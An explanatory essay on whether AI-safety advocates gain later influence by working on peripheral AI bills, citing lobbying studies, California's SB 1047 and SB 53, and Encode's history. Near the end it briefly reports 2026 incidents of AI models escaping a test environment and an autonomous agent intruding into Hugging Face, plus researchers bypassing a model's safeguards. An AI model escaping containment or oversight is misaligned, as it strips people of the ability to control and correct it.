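# Taking part in policy debates that seem peripheral to existential risk, and how it shapes later influence

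## The argument for joining debates that seem peripheral

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers and campaigners think advanced AI poses such a risk. Much of what legislatures debate about AI concerns other issues, such as chatbots that befriend children, weapons, privacy, and the right of states to pass their own AI laws. Since at least 2020, some safety advocates, meaning people and groups who seek policy mainly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from AI, have argued for joining those debates anyway. They think influence over later, larger decisions goes to people who were already useful on earlier, smaller ones.

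*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in the states by August. Suppose a state legislator who is writing such a bill to protect children asks a group that worries about extinction to help. The group could agree and spend months on parental notices and suicide-prevention protocols, or it could decline and keep its few staff on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

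One such group, the Future of Life Institute, released a model bill on 24 July without waiting for a request. Its *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) is a complete text with a blank for the state's name. Any chatbot open to the general public would have to pass a safety evaluation before release. A state agency would write the standards, keep a roster of at least five independent evaluators and assign one to each company, which could not choose its evaluator or pay it directly. The evaluator would try to make the system misbehave, including in long conversations with simulated children, and would repeat the evaluation after any substantive change to the underlying model. A company would be liable for injuries its chatbot caused even if it had taken all reasonable care, and it could not argue in its defence that the model had acted on its own.

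The evaluation must cover five kinds of harm to minors, from emotional dependency to financial exploitation. It does not have to cover extinction or loss of control over an AI system, and the bill does not apply to models that a company uses only in-house. Still, this child-safety bill includes outside testing before release and strict liability, which many safety advocates want for frontier AI.

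### What makes an issue peripheral

People in the field long sorted their worries into "near-term" and "long-term". Lucas Perry gave the usual examples as host of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *On the Long-term Importance of Current AI Policy* (2020). His near-term examples were biased algorithms and jobs lost to automation, and his long-term example was a superintelligence with the wrong values that causes human extinction. Perry wanted to bridge the two because the technology and rules that people choose now shape the world in which more powerful systems arrive.

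The split was also a quarrel between two groups of people. Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, described it in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said many people in AI ethics suspected those who talked about superintelligence of feeding hype that sent money to a handful of companies and drew attention away from real harms. The other camp, he said, thought algorithmic bias was a small problem compared with everybody dying. A listener had asked why people who worry about the same technology were not natural allies, and Klein answered that they disagreed about what kind of thing the technology is.

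The labels "near-term" and "long-term" have become less useful because they sort problems by when they were expected to arise, and those expectations have changed. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders whose signatories cited recent incidents of AI models escaping human oversight (ARI, 2026). Loss of oversight had been the standard example of a long-term risk.

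"Peripheral" is more useful if it means that an issue's direct effect on existential risk looks small, however important the issue is otherwise. A bill's subject doesn't settle whether it is peripheral in this sense, as two bills on children's chatbots show. A federal bill described in Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) would require family accounts and parental consent for children under 13, and it is hard to see how that would ever bear on a catastrophe. The original version of California's AB 1064 would have made companies put their models through a safety audit. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, Danny Weiss of the children's group Common Sense Media argued that such testing, broadly applied, could also help prevent AI-assisted weapons or a loss of control. The institutions involved (an agency, a roster of evaluators,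 a habit of testing before release) could plausibly help with those risks. The tests themselves seem less likely to help, since an evaluator who is good at spotting grooming may know nothing about pathogens.

The Future of Life Institute drafted a children's bill and, two months later, signed the September letter, which left such rules out of its minimum for federal law. That minimum was binding government standards for advanced AI, mandatory independent audits and room for states to go further. The signatories listed additional chatbot protections for children among other measures that deserve attention. The institute's two positions are consistent if the children's bill is worth having partly for what it leads to.

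### Who writes an AI law

After a member of the US Congress introduces a bill, the responsible committee holds hearings and amends it. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text before it goes to the president. Committee staff do much of the drafting and choose whom to consult, and this is the stage when outsiders can get their wording into a law. Staff on the family-accounts bill told Axios that they had drawn on hearings and on parents' advocates, that AI companies had seen the text, and that they expected to make changes. Later stages are slower and more public. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears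 Panel*), while several senators called the House package "toothless".

Some state legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a weakened version of AB 1064 in October 2025. Eleven months later he signed a set of children's bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Congress can undo such laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would do so for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

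The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend each proposal and must agree on a final text. Much happens before the proposal. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but by early 2020 a group of more than fifty experts had already spent well over a year on ethical principles for AI, and the Commission was about to publish a white paper of policy options. The EU adopted the act in 2024.

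### The case in 2020: Moës and Brown

Perry's guests in February 2020 were Nicolas Moës, who represented the think tank The Future Society in Brussels, and Jared Brown, who handled government affairs for the Future of Life Institute and had earlier worked for the research service that briefs Congress. Both worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do, but they worked mostly on policy that rarely mentioned it.

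Perry condensed Moës's case into five reasons:

1. Officials will take advice on long-term AI policy from people with experience of short-term AI policy.
2. Very few people in government or policy circles care about AGI safety.
3. Current decisions can prepare the ground for later ones or, more rarely, shape AGI policy directly through "evergreen" texts that still fit as the technology changes.
4. The work teaches skills that are useful for other causes.
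5. Hardly anyone is doing it, so the return on effort is good.

Moës put most weight on experience. When general-purpose systems arrive, he argued, officials will turn to people who have spent ten or twenty years helping to regulate the field, and a newcomer will not have the same authority. Officials might find advocates who talked only about AGI irrelevant, and then give them fewer chances to gain that experience. He thought it was still too early to raise AGI in Brussels policy discussions at all, though he knew of a couple of policymakers who would be keen to talk about it.

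Brown's main concern was timing. He said governments return to a subject perhaps once every five or ten years, so someone who brings a brilliant idea three years late has probably missed the chance to influence policy. He also pointed to decisions that look routine but add up, such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm, or how much of each year's research budget goes to safety.

Brown's warning fits Europe rather well, since anyone who waited three years to join the debate in Brussels would have found the AI Act far along. It fits Washington less well, because the Senate was still working on a federal framework in September 2026. The point about scarcity has also weakened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a pipeline of safety-minded people who had found work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The two men based their claim that experience brings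 influence on their knowledge of how capitals work, and did not trace a case in which someone's work on a small AI issue later gave them influence over a big one.

### The case in 2023: Klein's complaint

Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, interviewed Klein, a journalist who had lived in Washington for 14 years. When Wiblin asked what makes policy ideas succeed, Klein asked which AI proposals in Congress Wiblin liked best. Wiblin said he was not following American policy closely enough to know.

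Klein complained that his friends in the field told him they feared everyone would die, yet they had not heard of Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They had not read the speech in which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out his approach to AI law, and they did not know who Ted Lieu, a congressman active on AI, was. Meanwhile, the president needed to talk to somebody, and he talked to the heads of the AI companies.

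Klein based this on his view that lawmakers rely on a surprisingly small number of people. On any given issue, he said, about seven end up mattering, and the job is to find out who they are and whom they listen to. He expected Congress to act on AI after something went wrong, and then to take up ideas already in circulation from sources it knew and trusted. He gave examples of tiny organisations that had become important in this way, though Wiblin later noted that in one of them Klein had confused two think tanks with similar names.

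Klein's advice partly overlaps with that of Moës and Brown. He told advocates to open offices in Washington, get to know staff and publish detailed proposals, but he did not tell them to work on children's or privacy bills. He thought advocates could win politically by demanding that companies meet some standard before releasing a product, but not by demanding a pause because AI might kill everyone. The Safe AI for Kids Act contains the kind of requirement he recommended.

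### Why advocates had stayed away

Klein found it odd that so many people who feared AI worked at the companies building it and so few worked in Washington. Wiblin's explanation was that, until recently, most of them had expected no serious interest from mainstream politics, and so had been extremely pessimistic about whether government could play a useful role. He called this "a massive blunder" and believed they would have seen the opening if they had thought more concretely about how events would unfold.

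Klein was less charitable. He said anyone could have predicted that powerful AI would attract regulators, and that the real reason was that people who love AI like to live among others who love AI, which means San Francisco. Wiblin had a better defence of the old choice: if AI improves very suddenly, the decisions that matter may be made inside the company, before a legislature has time to act. This evidence is only two men's recollection of a community, and the careers of Moës and Brown show that the reluctance was never total. But Wiblin had been worried about AI for more than a decade and was criticising his own side, which makes his account easier to believe.

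### The argument in steps

Put together, the two statements come to something like this:

1. Lawmakers will write the major AI laws in short periods, with long quiet stretches between them.
2. In those periods they will rely on a few sources they already trust.
3. Advocates earn that trust beforehand, largely through work on other matters.
4. Early laws constrain later ones.
5. So safety advocates should take part now in live policy debates (disputes over a bill, rule or treaty that officials are currently deciding), including those that look peripheral.

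Each premise can fail while the others hold. Lawmaking might be steady, so that an advocate who misses this year's bill can try again next year. A hundred chatbot bills in the states seem closer to steady activity than to a burst. Or the burst might come too late to matter. Klein himself conceded that if AI capabilities rise steeply enough, policy will lag so far behind that little remains except hope.

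Lawmakers may well rely on a few sources and still have no room for advocates, because those sources are already companies. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were helping to write state chatbot bills and seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. An advocate could take this as a reason to participate, or as evidence that participating achieves little against a company with lobbyists in every capital.

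The whole case for peripheral work as a route to access depends on trust carrying over from one subject to another, and it might not. A staffer who has learned to call the Future of Life Institute about self-harm protocols may keep doing so, but ask someone else about systems that resist shutdown. Neither the 2020 nor the 2023 statement does much to address this worry.

Finally, early laws may not last. Three years of federal preemption would override much of what the states have enacted. If early laws do last, their mistakes will too, including those that safety advocates helped write.

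The premises also lead to different choices of bill. If legal text lasts, it is worth shaping even if nobody remembers who shaped it, and advocates should look for the few bills whose wording could one day reach frontier AI, such as one on pre-release testing but not one on parental consent. If trust is what lasts, a bill's subject hardly matters, and advocates should care much more about who sponsors it. Either way, the argument needs a further premise that the list omits, that the work achieves at least as much as the same people could have achieved by spending those months on frontier AI.

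## How work on smaller bills earns access to lawmakers

Access means being able to get a hearing from the people who write or decide a policy. People who favour peripheral work think a group can earn it in stages. Suppose a legislator's office is working on a chatbot bill and has two people to read the research, answer objections and write the text. A group offers them a draft clause, or a table of what other states have tried. The staff use some of it and find that the figures are right and that the group has pointed out the weak spots itself. A year later the same office has a larger AI bill and just as little time, so the staff call the group because they have already checked its work.

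The last stage is the most uncertain, because when a larger bill comes up, staff have to think of the people they know from a smaller one. Access also differs from influence, since a group can have a standing invitation to a lawmaker's office without changing what the lawmaker does.

The early stages fit a well-known theory of lobbying. Political scientists had noticed by 1963 that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they are trying to buy votes or change minds. To explain this, Hall and Deardorff (2006) proposed in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying is mostly free labour for allies. They assumed that a legislator has to work to affect policy, and that she and her staff lack the time for everything they care about. A lobbyist who provides research, political intelligence and drafting lets her do more on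 an issue she already wanted to pursue.

This would explain why lawmakers' offices seek out groups that can't offer campaign money or voters. Hall and Deardorff's examples include the Cato Institute and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, think tanks that offices regularly ask to testify.

According to the theory, this kind of help lets a legislator do more without changing her aims. A group that spends a spring on self-harm protocols makes a child-safety legislator more productive on child safety. If she has no interest in catastrophic risk, she will not call the group about a frontier AI bill, because she will not be working on one. The early help therefore leads to later access only with legislators who take up the larger issue for their own reasons.

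### The groups Klein had in mind

Klein claims that about seven people end up mattering on any issue, because most members of Congress follow a few colleagues who know the subject. In the 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said a key policy can come about because the person in charge of a subcommittee has known a particular analyst for years. A group therefore needs only a few friends, though it can't easily tell in advance which ones it will need.

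Klein's best example was a small nonprofit in Washington where Jerry Brito pushed for laws favourable to cryptocurrency. Klein recalled that it had six people, or perhaps a dozen. When a big fight over crypto broke out in Congress, offices started calling the group because it had already been in Washington getting to know people. He also mentioned the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which he considers one of the most effective nonprofits anywhere. He guessed that it had about 100 staff and was sure it had fewer than 200.

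Both organisations got calls about the subject they had always worked on. Brito's group was working on crypto before the crypto fight, and the Center had spent many years on the social safety net. These examples illustrate the value of arriving early, but they don't show that help on one subject leads to calls about another, and peripheral work depends on that link. Klein also didn't say what the calls to Brito's group achieved.

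Klein's one example from AI confused two think tanks. Chuck Schumer launched his framework for AI law with a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Klein told Wiblin that Schumer had gone to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University group with funding from effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Klein saw Schumer's choice as a benefit of that funding. He also said that Schumer was clearly in touch with CSET's people, but it is hard to know how much of that claim came from the same mix-up.

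### What lobbyists' contacts are worth

A 1995 law requires American lobbyists to disclose their clients and fees, so economists can estimate what a contact is worth. But a former Senate aide who earns well as a lobbyist might be selling either knowledge or an acquaintance with the senator. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates the two by looking at what happened to lobbyists' fees when the senator left office, since the departure makes the contact lose its value without changing what the lobbyist knows about policy.

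Lobbyists who had worked for a senator saw their revenue fall by 24% when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger when the senator had more seniority or more powerful committee seats. Using slightly lower figures from a working paper, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen estimated in *The Power of K Street* that a typical lobbyist's practice lost $177,000 a year. Revenue had not been falling before the senator left, which counts against another explanation they considered, that weak aides had worked for senators already in decline. An earlier version of *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found a similar drop for former House aides only in some cases, such as when the member had served for a long time. That fits Klein's view that a few lawmakers matter far more than the rest.

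These lobbyists had been on the senator's staff, though, a much closer tie than a group is likely to form by working on one chatbot bill. Revenue is also only an indirect measure of access, since it reflects what clients will pay in the hope of a hearing, and they could be overpaying.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the roles of contacts and expertise among about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists who worked on a narrow range of issues as specialists. They could not observe contacts directly, so they counted a lobbyist as connected to any politician whose campaign the lobbyist had donated to. The median donation was $500, which they argued was too small to explain the advantage of connected lobbyists and must be a sign of a longer relationship.

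Lobbying firms report how much each client paid them for a period's work, which averaged $63,200. Clients paid 8 to 10% more if the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, and 3 to 5% more if it included a specialist. Bertrand and colleagues then followed individual lobbyists as they moved between teams, and found that clients still paid more for those with many contacts but not for specialists.

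One of their results bears on whether trust carries over between subjects. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, say, the lobbyists connected to that legislator became more likely to work on defence as well. Their contacts were evidently useful on a subject they had not worked on before. That is encouraging for peripheral work, but the lobbyists were following the same politician. If different lawmakers write the chatbot bill and the frontier AI bill, this result gives no reason to expect that helping the first group will earn access to the second.

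Another of their results casts doubt on Nicolas Moës's expectation that officials would turn to people with ten or twenty years in the field. When spending on an issue boomed, more lobbyists worked on it, but a smaller share of them were specialists. The specialists' revenue did not rise, apparently because clients were content to hire newcomers. Moës was talking about officials, who may be choosier than clients, so he could still be right. But anyone who plans to be the trusted veteran when frontier AI reaches the top of the agenda can expect to compete with many newcomers.

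### Who gets a meeting

The best direct measure of access comes from an experiment in the summer of 2013. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group e-mailed 191 House offices, all of one party, to ask for a meeting between the member and about a dozen local supporters. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. A randomly chosen third of the offices read that the visitors were "local campaign donors", and the rest read that they were "local constituents". The e-mails were otherwise identical, and the group followed up once if it got no reply.

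| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations made little difference to whether a meeting took place, and the small gap in the bottom row could easily be chance. But it made a large difference to who attended. About eight of 64 offices sent the member or a chief of staff to meet the donors, compared with three of 127 for the constituents. These numbers are small, but Kalla and Broockman calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times.

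In more than four offices out of ten, someone spoke with constituents the office had no particular reason to know, after at most two e-mails. A first meeting with junior staff evidently doesn't require years of groundwork, which is somewhat encouraging for groups that would rather skip the smaller bills and start with extinction. Senior people's time is much scarcer, but in this experiment a hint of money was enough to get more of it, even with no record of past help. Kalla and Broockman did not vary whether the group had been useful to the office before, so their results don't show whether reliability gains the same access as money.

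Kalla and Broockman also looked at whether the legislators signed on to the bill. Only nine did during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and several of those had never replied to the request. They concluded that this was little evidence about influence either way.

### Meetings that changed nobody's position

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) measured one kind of influence, whether legislators publicly backed a bill after a lobbyist had briefed them. They ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, and found no effect in any experiment.

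The first experiment comes closest to the situation of a small advocacy group. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, still went to meetings of its Veterans Caucus, and interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He already had the kind of standing that work on smaller bills is supposed to earn. Camp and colleagues assigned him 24 legislators at random, and he met 22 of them. He briefed each one in person on four bills drawn at random from sixteen that would help veterans.

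Legislators put their names to 13.5% of the bills on his list for them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After adjusting for some bills being more popular than others, Camp and colleagues estimated the difference at minus 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

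A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings to other legislators, who backed 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues think legislators trusted the staffer more, but the figure is inflated because the random draw happened to give the staffer two of the most popular bills unusually often. After correcting for this, support was four points higher than in the control group, with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. An experiment from the previous year provides stronger evidence, since the same staffer's briefings raised support by about five points.

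The other three experiments tested a more limited form of lobbying. A college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding and asked for supportive tweets. Hardly anyone tweeted, with or without the information. The college's lobbyist tried in two successive years, so Camp and colleagues could test whether repeated contact helped. Support was 1.2% among legislators briefed both times and 2.4% among those never briefed, but with 85 cases in each group, that is one tweet versus two.

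Personal contact may influence lawmakers more than information does. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others in which lobbyists spoke to legislators' staff about a budget item. The legislators' public support for the item rose by 12 points, but the lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner, not when they talked in the capitol building.

The veteran had excellent access but no measurable influence, which is a good reason not to count meetings as achievements. It doesn't refute the case for working on smaller bills, though. The bills in these experiments already had nearly final wording, and the lobbyists were trying to win over large numbers of legislators. Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may matter more earlier, when someone is drafting a bill or deciding whether it will move forward. A staffer who calls a trusted group about a frontier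 AI bill already wants a bill and needs help with the text. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict that lobbying helps allies like this staffer but doesn't convert undecided legislators.

None of these experiments measured help with the text of bills, and that gap extends across the whole field. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019), a review of the research, lists lobbying's effect on lawmakers' policy choices as one of the main unresolved problems.

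### Encode's route to frontier AI bills

Among AI groups, Encode has the history that seems to fit this mechanism best. *Sneha Revanur*, Encode Justice's biography of its founder, dates the group's launch to July 2020, when Revanur was 15. She worried then that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to algorithms that were biased or didn't work. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she had doubted that AI would ever become very capable, and that friends had tried and failed to persuade her otherwise. She changed her mind in her first year at university, when ChatGPT came out and she began using language models every day.

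By the spring of 2024 Encode was working on frontier AI. Sneha Revanur testified twice that year on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced models, according to her CalMatters page. Encode co-sponsored the bill, a role California allows outside organisations to hold, and Revanur said this got Encode into many of the negotiations. The governor vetoed SB 1047 but a year later signed SB 53, a milder successor that Encode had also co-sponsored.

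Encode also worked on sexual deepfakes, which are fake pornographic images and videos of real people. Revanur wrote guidance for schools in *School District Brief* after reports of boys as young as 13 using deepfake tools. Encode campaigned for months for a bipartisan bill against the online abuse of intimate images, and 80,000 Hours credits the group with helping to make sharing deepfake pornography a crime.

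Encode's work on deepfakes and frontier AI seems to have gone on side by side. *Sunny Gandhi*, Tech Policy Press' short biography of Encode's vice president of political affairs, describes him as leading the work on SB 1047 and also promoting bills against AI-generated exploitation. The dates don't really support a sequence in which work on biased algorithms gave access to debates about deepfakes, which then gave access to debates about frontier AI.

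Revanur's account of what helped later also starts with SB 1047. She said that campaign gave Encode a working relationship with the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. It also built a coalition, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI, and brought the issue to the governor's attention, all of which made SB 53 easier. Her account of access growing from one bill to the next is believable, but both bills were about frontier AI. And a group could co-sponsor SB 1047 without first working on bias or deepfakes, since the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which has concentrated on catastrophic risks from the beginning, was also a co-sponsor.

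The early work on algorithms probably also helped by making Revanur known. According to her biography, she was invited to a White House roundtable on AI with Vice President Kamala Harris, named on *Time* magazine's first list of influential people in AI, and went to Davos in 2024. She is unlikely to have received this attention if she had not already been running an AI organisation. But the biography also describes her as the youngest person at each. A teenager with a view on AI was a novelty at a time when ChatGPT was making politicians curious about the subject, so it is impossible to say how much of the attention she owed to her record.

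Encode has also changed a great deal since it began as a network of unpaid high-school and college students. The students could get many people to call their member of Congress, but Revanur found it hard to turn this into political results, and Encode moved towards professional staff and partnerships with established groups. Its general counsel now reviews the text of each bill that partners ask it to support. If lawmakers' offices value Encode for work of that quality, the credit belongs largely to its professional staff, and a new group could hire such staff without first spending years on other subjects.

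Part of Encode's prominence came from a dispute with OpenAI. Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, wrote in a summary that OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel at his home in 2025, after Encode opposed the company's plan to restructure. A sheriff's deputy arrived while the lawyer was having dinner with his wife. The story went viral and brought Encode more attention than it had ever had.

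When Qureshi suggested that SB 53 might have passed without Encode, Revanur called the objections fair. New reasoning models had made policymakers in Sacramento more anxious about AI, and an expert commission that the governor set up after the veto had recommended the core of the new bill. She still thought SB 1047 had helped bring about both. Testimony from Wiener's staff about why they chose to work with Encode would be stronger evidence than Revanur's account, since she founded the group and has every reason to believe its earlier work led to its later success.

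Revanur's complaint about her opponents is a better example of trust carrying over between subjects. She said the technology companies' lobbyists are familiar faces who have built relationships over five, ten or fifteen years, often in fights that had nothing to do with AI. If she is right, trust does carry over, and so far this has mostly helped the companies.

### How a group loses its access

Contacts are between particular people, so they can be lost when someone leaves. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* found that former aides lost about a quarter of their lobbying revenue when one politician retired or lost an election, and had not made up the loss three years later. When Camp and colleagues repeated their experiment in one legislature after a year, 26 of the 206 legislators in the second round had not been members the year before. When staff leave, their office loses their knowledge of who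 was reliable. Lobbyists have followed legislators to new committees, which suggests that a staffer who moves to another office that deals with AI may keep the contact. One who goes to work for an AI company probably won't. Advocacy groups lose staff too, and an office that trusted a particular analyst has no special reason to trust the replacement.

When a different party takes power, many of a lobbyist's contacts can lose value at once. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists with Republican ties earned more than those with Democratic ties while Republicans held power, by as much as 30% in the first year of George W. Bush's second term. For a group like Encode, a connection to Vice President Harris's office was worth much less after January 2025. Expertise offers some protection. Among the lobbyists connected to a given politician, specialists were more likely than others to come from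 the opposite party, so politicians do seem willing to listen to experts from the other side. Such contacts were still uncommon. Specialists from the other party made up only 7.6% of a typical politician's contacts, while 59.1% were non-specialists from the politician's own party.

Groups can also lose the money they need to keep lobbying. Guarding Against Pandemics, which Gabe Bankman-Fried ran, lobbied Congress in 2021 and 2022 for federal spending on pandemic prevention. It depended on money from his brother Sam, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Most of the staffers the group had briefed were still in their jobs, but the group had lost its funding, and offices that had welcomed its help now had a reason not to mention it.

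Sam Bankman-Fried had also been one of the largest political donors in the country. Judging by the effect of the word "donors" in CREDO's e-mails, his brother's group may have gained some of its access because of the money, however good its briefings were. A group in that position can easily believe that its own work earned the access.

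## Having proposals ready when an incident forces lawmakers to act

A group's access is most useful when lawmakers suddenly want to pass something and need a draft. Political scientists have two well-known accounts of how such moments arise, and both imply that people who start writing after the crisis are usually late.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, explains why policy often stays much the same for years and then changes quickly, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium, after a term from palaeontology. Congress can attend to only a few subjects at once, so it leaves most of them to small circles of officials, committee members and companies, who keep policy roughly where it is. When a subject's public image changes, other committees, courts and states claim a say, each newcomer attracts more, and policy moves a long way in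 a few years. One of their cases is American nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission and a friendly joint committee of Congress promoted for two decades. A disaster can break up such a circle, but critics had largely broken up this one before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Congress had abolished both the commission and the joint committee by 1977.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He described three streams that run mostly separately:

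- Problems come to officials' notice through statistics, complaints and disasters.
- Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics changes with elections, public mood and turnover in office.

A policy window is the short period when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. Somebody has to connect them, and Kingdon found that this person often already had a favourite proposal and was waiting for a problem to attach it to. The window closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or when they fail and move on.

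In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the journalist Ezra Klein said that ambitious policy ideas should be publicly available before a crisis, not kept in a drawer until one comes, as Rob Wiblin had suggested. By then, critics should have tested the ideas in public, and the ideas should come from a source that lawmakers already know and trust. Klein defended think-tank reports that seem to go unread, saying that perhaps seven people read one, but five of them are congressional staff working on the issue. He also said that, as he understood it, *Jump-Starting America*, a book by two economists, had been important to the CHIPS bill, which funded semiconductors and research.

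Klein's requirement that ready proposals come from a known and trusted source connects them to peripheral work. Kingdon's theory requires an advocate who is expert, persistent and listened to, but that person could have spent a whole career on one subject.

Most of the time, policy does not change. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner and four colleagues asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently been working on, then followed those 98 issues for four years. Policy did not change at all on about six in ten of them, though when it did change, the change was usually substantial. Somebody was already paying lobbyists to work on these issues, so an idea without such backing presumably has worse odds. An advocate who prepares a bill should therefore expect several years without a result, which is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the important decisions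 about AI are only a few years away.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 is the best case of a proposal that failed and stayed on the shelf. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its final version contained:

- a written safety plan, which the developer had to follow and publish in redacted form;
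- reports of safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- protection for employees who reported dangers;
- a yearly independent audit;
- the ability to shut a model down completely;
- a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack;
- plans for a public computing cluster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He asked a group of academics for advice.

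Wiener came back in early 2025 with SB 53, which at first contained only the whistleblower protections and the computing cluster, two of the less disputed parts of the old bill. In June the academics recommended published safety plans and incident reports, and he added both. He also added independent audits starting in 2030 but removed them before the final vote. The law that Newsom signed in September 2025 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on release.

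New York's RAISE Act, by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, followed a similar course. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has since joined California and New York, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Requirements for companies to disclose information to the public or the state survived, but provisions that would have let somebody else check a company's work or stop a release were dropped.

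The same few people carried the text forward. Wiener wrote both California bills, and Encode and Economic Security California Action, a group mainly concerned with economic policy, co-sponsored them. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 for the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, then moved to Encode and worked on SB 53 as its general counsel. A drafter who has been through one round of objections knows which clauses caused them, and Calvin could take that knowledge to his new employer.

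This history supports having proposals ready, but it doesn't fit the crisis model very well. No disaster preceded SB 53. The bill had a chance because the governor, who had vetoed an earlier one, was willing to sign a milder version. Its text also depended little on work in other fields, since most of what Wiener and Calvin reused came from the vetoed bill on the same subject.

### The incidents of summer 2026

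Klein guessed in 2023 that Congress would move after something fairly banal, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or a huge scam that exploited a software flaw. The event that came was a hack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the company relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the agent. Five days later, Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one.

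Models that OpenAI was testing internally for their ability to attack computer systems broke out of the test environment, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A month earlier, the Commerce Department had placed export controls on two new Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June.

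More warnings came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public. On 24 September the attorneys general of 23 states cited the Hugging Face case in a letter asking Congress for federal oversight of safety testing, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026).

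### How much of the federal text was already written

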